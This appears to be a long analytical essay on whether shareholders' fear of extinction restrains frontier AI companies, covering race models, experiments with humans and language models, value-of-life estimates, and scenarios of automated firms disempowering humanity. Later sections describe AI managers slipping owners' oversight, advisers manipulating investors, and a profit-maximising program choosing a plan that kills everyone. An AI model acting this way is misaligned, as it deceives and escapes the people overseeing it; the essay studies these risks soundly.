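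If the rival is unsafe, owners who value their lives as well as their money should still choose the unsafe path. Suppose they value staying alive at 1,000 on the same scale. They then expect (1 − p) × 1,005.4 if they are safe and (1 − p) × 1,068 if they aren't. Against a safe rival, they expect 1,059 if they are safe and (1 − p) × 1,121.6 if they aren't, so they should choose safety once p exceeds 5.6 percent, compared with 51.5 percent if they value only money. Under these assumptions, the shareholder argument gives owners a strong reason not to start a race, but no reason to leave one that somebody else has started.

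This is the logic behind the common reply that someone else will build the technology anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The reply is sound if the rival will go ahead regardless and the company's own work adds no danger.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about added danger. Suppose instead that each unsafe company adds a separate risk p of a disaster that ruins everyone. Both companies then survive with probability 1 − p if one is unsafe and (1 − p)² if both are. If the owners care only about money, they should leave the race once p exceeds 92.1 percent, just as they should when the risk is private. If they also value their lives at 1,000, they should leave once p exceeds about 5.9 percent. Separate risks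 seem more realistic than a single fixed one, since each developer trains its own models and can lose control of them. A company that enters the race may also push its rival to go faster. Either effect gives owners who fear extinction more reason to hold back than the slogan suggests.

Whether the rival will press ahead is also uncertain. A competitor that takes over a Pentagon contract another company refused might still turn down a project it thought likely to kill its own staff.

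*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts. Companies prefer early profits to late ones, they ignore the danger they create for their rivals, and they are competing for a prize that not all of them can win. A perfectly enforced agreement between the companies could deal with the last two, but it wouldn't make the owners more patient.

### When companies can respond to each other

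The companies in the worked example choose once and keep to their choice. If they can choose again in every round, a company can exploit a rival that is always safe by being unsafe in just one round. Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds and p would be 90 percent for a company that was unsafe throughout. One unsafe round carries a risk of 10 percent and puts the company half a step ahead, which is enough to win. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that unconditional safety is never an equilibrium once players can use more flexible strategies.

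At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the strategy that survives in the model is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. A company that acts unsafely prompts its rival to do the same, so it gains little. This result depends partly on the rule that only a company that wins or ties faces the risk of disaster. A company just behind an unsafe rival therefore keeps what it has earned, whereas in a shared disaster it would lose everything too.

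In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

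The result depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the companies can't sustain a safe pace.
- If it is moderate, both racing and "pacing" (keeping level with safety research) are equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't.

High risk restrains companies here because the leader sets the level of danger. It can lower its own risk by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. A company level with a rival determined to race couldn't do this alone. In one of the paper's moderate cases, a leader whose rival keeps racing has an expected payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races on. The gain from racing is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the race going.

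Two companies can keep each other to a slower pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. At moderate levels of danger, this works only if each notices fairly quickly when the other speeds up. A company that can develop a model in secret for a long time can build a lead that makes cheating worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues concluded instead that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because the teams in their model choose only once and can use what they learn only to decide how much to gamble. Teams that can respond to each other can also use that knowledge to punish cheating. Developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies can respond to each other is closer to their situation. Racing tends to increase secrecy, however, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out,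 and that would make restraint harder to restore.

Racing may also slow safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a constant speed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for such research at each level of capability, including work assisted by the AI systems available at the time. Fudenberg and Koh find that slower progress on safety makes racing more attractive, so a race that slowed safety research would also become harder to stop.

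### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play their game, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a technology company facing one anonymous competitor and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved them forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game.

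The winner's prize of 100 was worth £2. Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race, and the risk was higher the more often they had been unsafe. Someone who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and players could see their risk on the screen as it grew.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, a barely statistically significant difference from the other groups. Players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, didn't predict how they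 played, though the researchers had expected it to.

The competitor's last move did predict unsafe choices. In one version of the analysis, seeing a competitor play unsafe multiplied a player's odds of doing so next by about 2.4. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 70 percent.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe than those who were ahead. The researchers interpret this as fear of losing the race, which makes sense because an unsafe move is the only way to catch up with a safe leader. But the link is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those who were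 ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they say the analysis can't establish causes.

The experiment moderately supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. It provides little evidence about how people behave when they risk ruin, since players could lose at most a few pounds. It also doesn't show how much competition matters, because there was no comparison group that faced the same risks without a competitor.

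### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the game with language models as the players, comparing seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time on average. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

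The models also reacted differently to falling behind. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The earnings in each round also changed with the number of players, so these results don't refute the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

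A sentence in the prompt could outweigh all of this. When the researchers told the models to act as risk-loving executives instead of very cautious ones, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also doubtful whether such models understand the game. When the researchers tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. These results are therefore poor evidence about how companies behave, and mainly show that an average rate of unsafe choices can hide very different reasons for them.

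### Reputation, agreements and doubt about the risk

The players in these experiments were anonymous and raced only once, so they had no reputation to protect. A real developer that cuts corners may later lose the trust of customers, recruits and regulators. That gives companies a reason to be careful which the worked example leaves out, but there would be no reputational penalty if humanity went extinct.

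Companies can also make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share technology, merge or adopt common aims, all of which would reduce enmity. The enforcement an agreement needs depends on the risk. In the worked example, two companies that had agreed to be safe would have no reason to cheat if p were 0.6. If p were 0.3, each could expect about 85 from cheating instead of 59 from keeping the agreement, so the agreement would need a penalty worth at least 26.

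Another option is for companies to commit in advance to sharing extreme profits, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyzes using Armstrong and colleagues' model. The effect depends on who receives the money. If the winner in the worked example had to give half the prize to the loser, mutual safety would be stable once p reached about 18 percent, instead of 51.5 percent. If all winners gave half their prize money to charity, the threshold would stay close to 51.5 percent, because two safe companies that tied would also have to give up half of theirs.

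These calculations all treat p as known, but nobody knows it for frontier AI, and people who work on the subject disagree widely about it. Suppose that one company in the worked example puts the risk at 20 percent and its rival puts it at 80. The optimistic company cuts corners because it expects about 97 from doing so against a safe rival, compared with 59 for staying safe. Its rival then expects 5.4 if it stays safe and 13.6 if it cuts corners too, so it cuts corners, even though it thinks this will probably ruin it. Better evidence about the risk could prevent this, but only if it persuaded the optimistic company.

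## What does an investor lose if humanity dies out?

In the race models, an owner's wish to stay alive was a number on an arbitrary scale. Putting a dollar value on that wish for a single investor makes it easier to compare with the profit the investor hopes to make. This section first considers only the money the investor would lose.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an investor cares only about her expected wealth. An unsafe project would raise everything she owns by a proportion g, but it carries a probability p of extinction, which would leave her with nothing. For each dollar she has now, she can expect (1 − p)(1 + g) dollars if the project goes ahead. She gains from it whenever

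(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, or equivalently p < g/(1 + g).

A gain of 25 percent (g = 0.25) justifies a risk of up to 20 percent. If the project would multiply her wealth by ten (g = 9), she should accept a risk of up to 90 percent. Investors in young technology companies often hope for returns of that size, so the prospect of worthless shares would hardly restrain them.

The rule is stricter for an investor who keeps most of her money outside AI, as large pension funds do, because extinction would wipe out her other investments too. If AI shares make up 5 percent of her wealth and the project raises their price by 25 percent, her wealth grows by only 1.25 percent, so she should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 1.2 percent.

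### The price of a life

To decide how much to spend on safer roads, governments estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $14.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's current official figure for studies that use 2025 as their base year (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The figure applies only to small risks, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million.

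Suppose a saver with $200,000 could gain $10,000 from a project with a 1 percent risk of extinction. If she cared only about wealth, she would accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent for that 5 percent gain. But she also values her life, and avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $142,000 to her, fourteen times what she would gain. For $10,000, she should refuse any risk above roughly 1 in 1,400.

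The same project would raise the value of a founder's $20 billion stake by a quarter, or $5 billion. At the official figure, the risk to his life is also valued at $142,000, which is trivial beside that gain. He would accept almost any risk below 20 percent, as he would if he placed no value on his own life.

The official figure is an average for ordinary Americans, though, and a billionaire can pay far more for his safety. To turn down the 1 percent risk, he would have to value his life at more than $475 billion, almost 24 times his fortune. He might still turn down the gamble, because another $5 billion would barely change how he lives.

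If extinction kills an investor who cares only about herself, losing her shares as well makes her no worse off, because she couldn't spend the money after her death anyway. The same is true of a fatal car crash, except that her children can inherit the shares after a crash, whereas extinction leaves nobody to inherit them. So the loss of the shares matters separately only if she cares about the people or causes that would have received them, and then she will surely mind her children's deaths more than their lost inheritance. The argument that the prospect of extinction restrains shareholders therefore depends much more on how much they value life than on how much they value their shares.

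### When more money stops mattering

Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. If γ is 1, every doubling of what someone spends adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit. The economists Growiec and Prettner, whose model appears below, regard 2 as realistic.

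In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used this idea to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He estimated that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less.

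In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the gain from another 10 percent of growth equals the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never start, for either value of γ.

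Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people can expect to live 100 years. These are the highest risks that people in the model should accept:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
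| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because it can't lift anyone above the ceiling.

Jones didn't calculate a limit for a billionaire, but his formula can be used to find one. Suppose the founder spends 2 percent of his fortune each year, which is $400 million, or 10,000 times the average, and a quarter more wealth would let him spend a quarter more. If γ is 1, he should accept a risk of up to about 1.4 percent, so he would still take the 1 percent gamble. If γ is 2, he should refuse any risk above about 1 in 350,000. An American with average spending, offered the same proportional rise, should accept a risk of up to 3.6 percent if γ is 1 and 3.2 percent if γ is 2. This supports the shareholder argument, because the people with the most AI shares may also have the least use for more money.

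*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets a far stricter limit for society. It assumes that AI takes over all economic decisions, growth jumps from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. Society should then go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 2, but should accept a risk of up to 45 percent when γ is 1.

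The limit of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live, and the limits they report imply a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from more money. In Jones's version with γ at 2, the average American consumes only seven times the level at which life stops being worth living. With a starting level of seven, Growiec and Prettner's formula would give a limit of about 8 percent. That is still cautious given 30 percent growth, but far less cautious than the limit they published.

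In both models, the population shares the gains from AI evenly, but an investor in a frontier developer could gain much more than the average person while facing the same risk of death.

### Longer lives

The last column of Jones's table weakens the shareholder argument. If AI could cure enough diseases to double life expectancy, people with γ at 2 should accept a 29 percent risk of extinction instead of 4.9 percent. They should accept more risk for longer lives because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years they put at risk.

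The break-even rule then applies to years instead of dollars. A 65-year-old executive who expects to live 20 more years, or 40 if AI goes well, and values every year equally should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. If he expects 200 years if AI goes well, he should accept up to 90 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

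In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die eventually. When he considers only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The argument requires AI to lengthen life a great deal, and soon enough to benefit the person making the choice. That person also has to consider waiting. If a five-year delay would halve the risk, a 40-year-old has good reason to wait, but an 80-year-old may not live long enough to benefit. Fear of death can therefore lead an elderly investor to oppose a delay that a younger one would support.

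People who want to live can still disagree about whether to speed up AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper as a case for doing so, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

### What people would pay together

Even without longer lives, selfish people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, valued a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than the economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it would justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the money removed the whole risk. For comparison, Jones noted that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit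 Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

He then built a more detailed model, in which the risk is 1 percent over the next ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With γ at 2 and no concern for future generations, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

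The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending that much for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version, Jones seems to have compared the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. His simpler estimate doesn't have this problem, and it supports the more modest claim that people who put the risk at 1 percent should pay several percent of their income to remove it, if spending could do so.

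Paying to remove the risk works only if nearly everyone pays. Suppose 340 million Americans could remove the 1 percent risk by contributing $100,000 each. If only one of them contributed, and safety rose in proportion to the money, she would get less than a tenth of a cent's worth of extra safety for her $100,000.

### Why one refusal may change nothing

Katja Grace argued in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) that people who hate the idea of extinction might still build or use an AI that makes it more likely, because they get the benefit while most of the harm falls on others. They have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to go ahead anyway.

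In one of her examples, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking power away from humanity, and she cares about that. But using the AI lawyer for her one case would add very little to the problem, and she isn't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid such a small contribution.

The other example is closer to the decisions that frontier developers make. A developer has to choose between releasing the largest model so far and trying to call the project off. He believes that some future model will be big enough to threaten humanity, and he puts the chance that it is this one at 1 percent. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career.

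If he valued humanity's future at ten times his career, which is selfish by some standards but hardly monstrous, a 1 percent chance of losing it would be as bad for him as losing a tenth of his career. If calling off the project would mean losing half his career, he would release the model. He would call it off only if he valued humanity's future at more than fifty times his career.

The example doesn't put a separate price on the developer's own life. At the official figure, a 1 percent risk of death would add $142,000, which a senior researcher at a frontier AI company can earn in less than a year. The developer would probably value his life more highly than the average American values theirs, so the risk might be enough to stop him if the disaster would come soon. The risk would matter less if he thought another company was about to release a similar model.

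The same choice recurs with each new model. If each of fifty models carried a separate 1 percent risk, the total chance of extinction would be about 39 percent, even though no single release looked reckless. Häggström (2025) warns about this cumulative risk in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, when discussing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies instead treated 2 percent as acceptable for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

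Grace's argument applies even more strongly to the saver. She was right to refuse when her refusal would have stopped the project. When it might not, she should give up the $10,000 only if her chance of stopping the project is at least 7 percent, since 7 percent of $142,000 is about $10,000. If she had put all her savings into Anthropic's offering, she would have owned about 2,400 of more than a billion shares sold, far too few to influence the company. If she hadn't invested, someone else would have bought those shares and Anthropic would have trained the same models.

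### Low estimates and long delays

The saver's refusal also depended on her believing that the chance of extinction was 1 percent. If she thought it was 1 in 10,000, the risk to her life would be equivalent to a loss of only $1,420, and she would take the $10,000. Nobody can show that this lower estimate is wrong. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates ranging from zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent. In a survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

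Investors don't hold a random sample of these opinions either. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to buy shares in an AI company or start one, so the owners will tend to be less worried than other people with the same evidence, although Anthropic's founders are an exception.

The motive is also weaker if extinction is further off. AI Impacts expects that in many scenarios extinction would come decades after the decisions that caused it. Suppose the saver can expect to live another 40 years. Extinction in 35 years would take only the last five of them. If she values every year equally, the 1 percent risk would then cost her about $17,750, instead of the $142,000 it would cost if extinction came tomorrow. If she also discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the cost falls to about $6,500. She should then take the $10,000 even if her refusal would certainly have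 stopped the project. She might still refuse for the sake of her children, who would have more years to lose.

An investor can also sell her shares and spend the money long before anything goes wrong. Selling doesn't protect her life, so it doesn't help her if extinction comes soon. But if the danger is decades away, selling removes most of the remaining threat to her wealth, because whoever holds the shares at the end bears that loss.

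### Executives would die too

Defenders of the shareholder argument can accept all this about savers and reply that a few executives, directors and large shareholders decide when to release a model. Each of them has a fair chance of changing the outcome, and if humanity died out, they would die along with their families and friends. If they are already rich and γ is 2, they could gain almost nothing that would make up for this. On this view, their fear could restrain a company even if its other shareholders never considered the risk.

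According to Growiec and Prettner, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all estimated the probability of human extinction at roughly 10 to 25 percent, yet all three have continued to build AI.

Those estimates are far above the founder's calculated limits, even the 1.4 percent limit for γ = 1. Perhaps the executives don't fully believe their own figures, or hope that AI will add decades to their lives. They may also think that stopping would achieve little. If giving up the project has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, the founder's limit rises from 1.4 to about 13 percent with γ at 1. With γ at 2, it rises only to about 1 in 35,000, so a founder to whom more money matters that little would still stop.

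But such a man might have retired already. Someone who keeps running a company after making billions presumably has ambitions beyond personal spending, such as gaining influence, earning a place in history or curing diseases. These needn't fade as his fortune grows, and Jones's formula doesn't include them. Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the leaders of AI companies are less risk-averse than most people, because their past success came from taking risks.

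Experts have risked everyone's lives, including their own, at least once before. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, though their report ended by recommending further work. The physicists were at war and thought the risk was far below 10 percent, but they went ahead with the test on the basis of a calculation that they themselves considered incomplete.

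The case suggests that fear of death is more likely to make people investigate a danger than to make them stop while they are still unsure. An executive convinced that a particular model would kill everyone within a month would almost certainly cancel its release, whatever that did to the share price. Evidence about AI is unlikely to be so clear. An executive can want very much to live and still approve the next release if they see only a small chance of disaster in each model, expect a rival to release something similar and hope that AI will cure cancer.

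## Could companies go on making money without human owners?

A company could go on making a profit without human owners, because profit is income minus costs, whoever owns the company. The shareholder argument assumes instead that a company's interests end when its owners die. Suppose software and robots ran every part of a steel company. If its human shareholders all died one night, the company could still deliver steel the next morning and collect payment from any customer that was also automated.

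With today's technology, human extinction would soon end profits too, because people operate the power stations, repair the machines and buy most of what companies sell. Companies could keep making money without people only if machines had already taken over production and much of the buying. Three well-known thought experiments about incentives describe how that might happen, but none estimates a probability from data.

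### Automated firms that trade with one another

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy" that drifts away from human purposes until it has no connection with them. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve people's lives, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement.

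The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program, because each change raises profits. A fund run by another algorithm buys the shares. Every step makes business sense, and without anyone having planned it, the company ends up selling its batteries for use in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

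Alexander also imagined a closed loop of two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that anyone would build such a loop on purpose, since companies exist to sell to people or to other companies that do. He also thought humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", because a human must have invested in the first company of any chain, though he was unsure about this. He was right about how the chain starts, but the owners at the end of it may not be people. Alexander noted that a philanthropist could set up an automated charity to support mathematical research, which would have no shareholders and could keep buying computers after its founder's death. He expected such bodies to hold only perhaps 0.1 percent of the world's money,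 but after human extinction theirs might be the only money still in use.

One reader objected that a few million very rich people would still own the first AI systems, and that their wishes would keep driving the economy. The argument for an ascended economy therefore needs a further reason why these owners would lose their influence.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, offered such a reason in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story of a "production web" goes like this:

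1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind those that do.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another, until together they can operate without anything from outside.
4. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.
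5. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Because goods are so cheap, it is hard to prove harm in court.
7. People finally realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but the facilities are now well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
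8. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next, so stopping a single company would achieve little.

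Critics have asked why an automated chief executive that pursued what its shareholders wanted would let them run out of oxygen. One answer is that the board meets regularly with the program at first, finds that the meetings slow the company down, and stops holding them. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but none wants to slow down first. This explains fairly well how boards might stop supervising their companies, but not why they would accept suffocation, so extinction follows only if they lose the power to intervene before they see the need.

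### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this power even if each AI system did roughly what it was told. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Companies serve people largely because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need their work. If AI systems did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would earn more by serving whoever still had money.

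Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which therefore depends less on its citizens. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would replace their lost wages, but it would also give the government economic power over them. The oil comparison supports the claim that such governments answer less to their citizens, but it is weaker evidence that they would let citizens starve, since oil states still rely on human soldiers and some share their wealth generously.

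The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but control a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy that increasingly serves the needs of AI systems. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't meet their basic needs because automated companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, but don't claim it must.

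### What a shareholding depends on

A share is an entry in a register, and it is worth something because people act on that entry. Suppose the saver with $200,000 had put it all into Anthropic's offering. If the company began to ignore its shareholders, she would need:

- a register that still listed her shares correctly;
- managers who obeyed the directors whom shareholders elect;
- a court that could understand what the company had done and would rule against it;
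- officials and police who could make the company comply.

Today people do or supervise all of this work. They can refuse an unlawful order, and most have their own savings and rights to protect. If AI systems took over these jobs, the saver could remain on the share register for years after her vote had stopped having any effect.

Owners' control over managers would probably weaken first. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge points out that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and that investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would also work faster than their owners and understand more. He argues that people could permanently lose control while still owning most of the economy. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagined advisers manipulating investors into believing that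 they have had an impact (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*).

### Richer on paper

Shareholders might not notice this loss in their account statements. Suppose the total value of companies grows by 30 percent a year, while the fraction that humans own shrinks by a tenth each year. After 20 years, human owners are 23 times richer but hold only 12 percent of the economy.

Millidge expects something like this, because human owners are unlikely to capture all the new wealth. If they lose 1 percent of their share to AI systems in each round of investment, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who began with most of the capital and political power but lost their dominance within one or two centuries, as factories and railways created new fortunes. The aristocrats could have invested in the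 new industries, but he argues that investors can't buy a share of everything, and that much of the growth goes to new companies that outsiders can't easily invest in.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that predicts the opposite. The essay argues that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, all investors will earn the same return and existing fortunes will keep their relative sizes. Both predictions could be right about competition among humans, but they differ over whether AI systems can build up capital of their own.

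A larger fortune may also buy less. If the saver's shares rise twentyfold to $4 million while automated companies drive up the price of food and energy fortyfold, she can afford only half as much of either as before. If a company takes her shares, she can recover them only if courts and police still act for people like her.

### Can an AI own shares?

Under present law an AI system can't hold shares in its own name, which seems to guarantee that profits end up with people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law so that AI systems can make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. They argue that without these rights, humans and AI systems will each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whereas small, repeated trades would give both sides a reason to remain at peace.

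Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, though they expect this to be mostly a stopgap. The more profit such a rule prevents, the more a company will gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

The present ban offers shareholders some protection. While courts enforce it, an AI system can't legally build up the independent fortune that Millidge fears. But a program can control a company without owning any of it, just as a human manager can, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the ban.

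### Would AI systems respect human property?

AI systems might enforce humans' property rights for reasons of their own, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias. He compared preparing for a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner has few skills to offer the locals and doesn't need to share their values, but does need them to respect property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, people could live comfortably on their investments, though no longer at the centre of events.

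In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems that relied on property rights wouldn't rob or kill humans, because that would undermine a system they valued, and each might fear that it would be next. His essay *The case for AI property rights* describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it, so it doesn't require humans and AI systems to like each other or be equally strong.

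This is a serious objection to the idea that AI systems would take everything, but a property system can survive when one group is dispossessed. The United States took land from Native Americans while its courts protected settlers' titles. AI systems could likewise protect one another's property but not that of humans, and the two groups would be easy to tell apart. AI systems might also acquire human wealth lawfully, through one-sided contracts or by lobbying for new laws.

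Even if Hanson is right, his view doesn't support the shareholder argument, because owners who expected their investments to stay safe after humans lost control would have less financial reason to prevent that loss of control.

### Would the owners notice?

Rich owners would presumably resist if they saw that they were losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, observes that if wages disappear and AI systems own nothing, all income will go to human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states number only a few dozen, few enough to strike a deal, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. The author guesses that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power despite well-aligned AI as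 it is to suffer either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few humans.

This is a good reply for the founders and heads of state, who would have both the motive and the means to intervene. It is less reassuring for the saver, who might lose her influence to those same few dozen people. It also depends on the advisers being truthful, and the notes concede that these safeguards would be much weaker if AI systems were misaligned. Owners may also see a danger and carry on, as the executives who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more have done.

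### Profit and the people who collect it

Telling an automated manager to maximise profit doesn't protect the owner's life. Suppose the manager can choose between a plan that earns $100 billion a year and one that earns $110 billion from automated customers but kills everyone. A program that counts only the company's profit will choose the second. Alexander raised the same problem with maximising shareholder value, since a program might pursue that goal even if doing so killed the shareholders, provided other automated companies could replace them as investors.

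A human director would reject the second plan because she wants to live. The shareholder argument therefore depends on the final say belonging to people who fear death, so it is stronger today than it would be in an economy run by automated managers. To keep that restraint, owners would need the power to halt a company's systems and would have to accept slower decisions while people checked each one.

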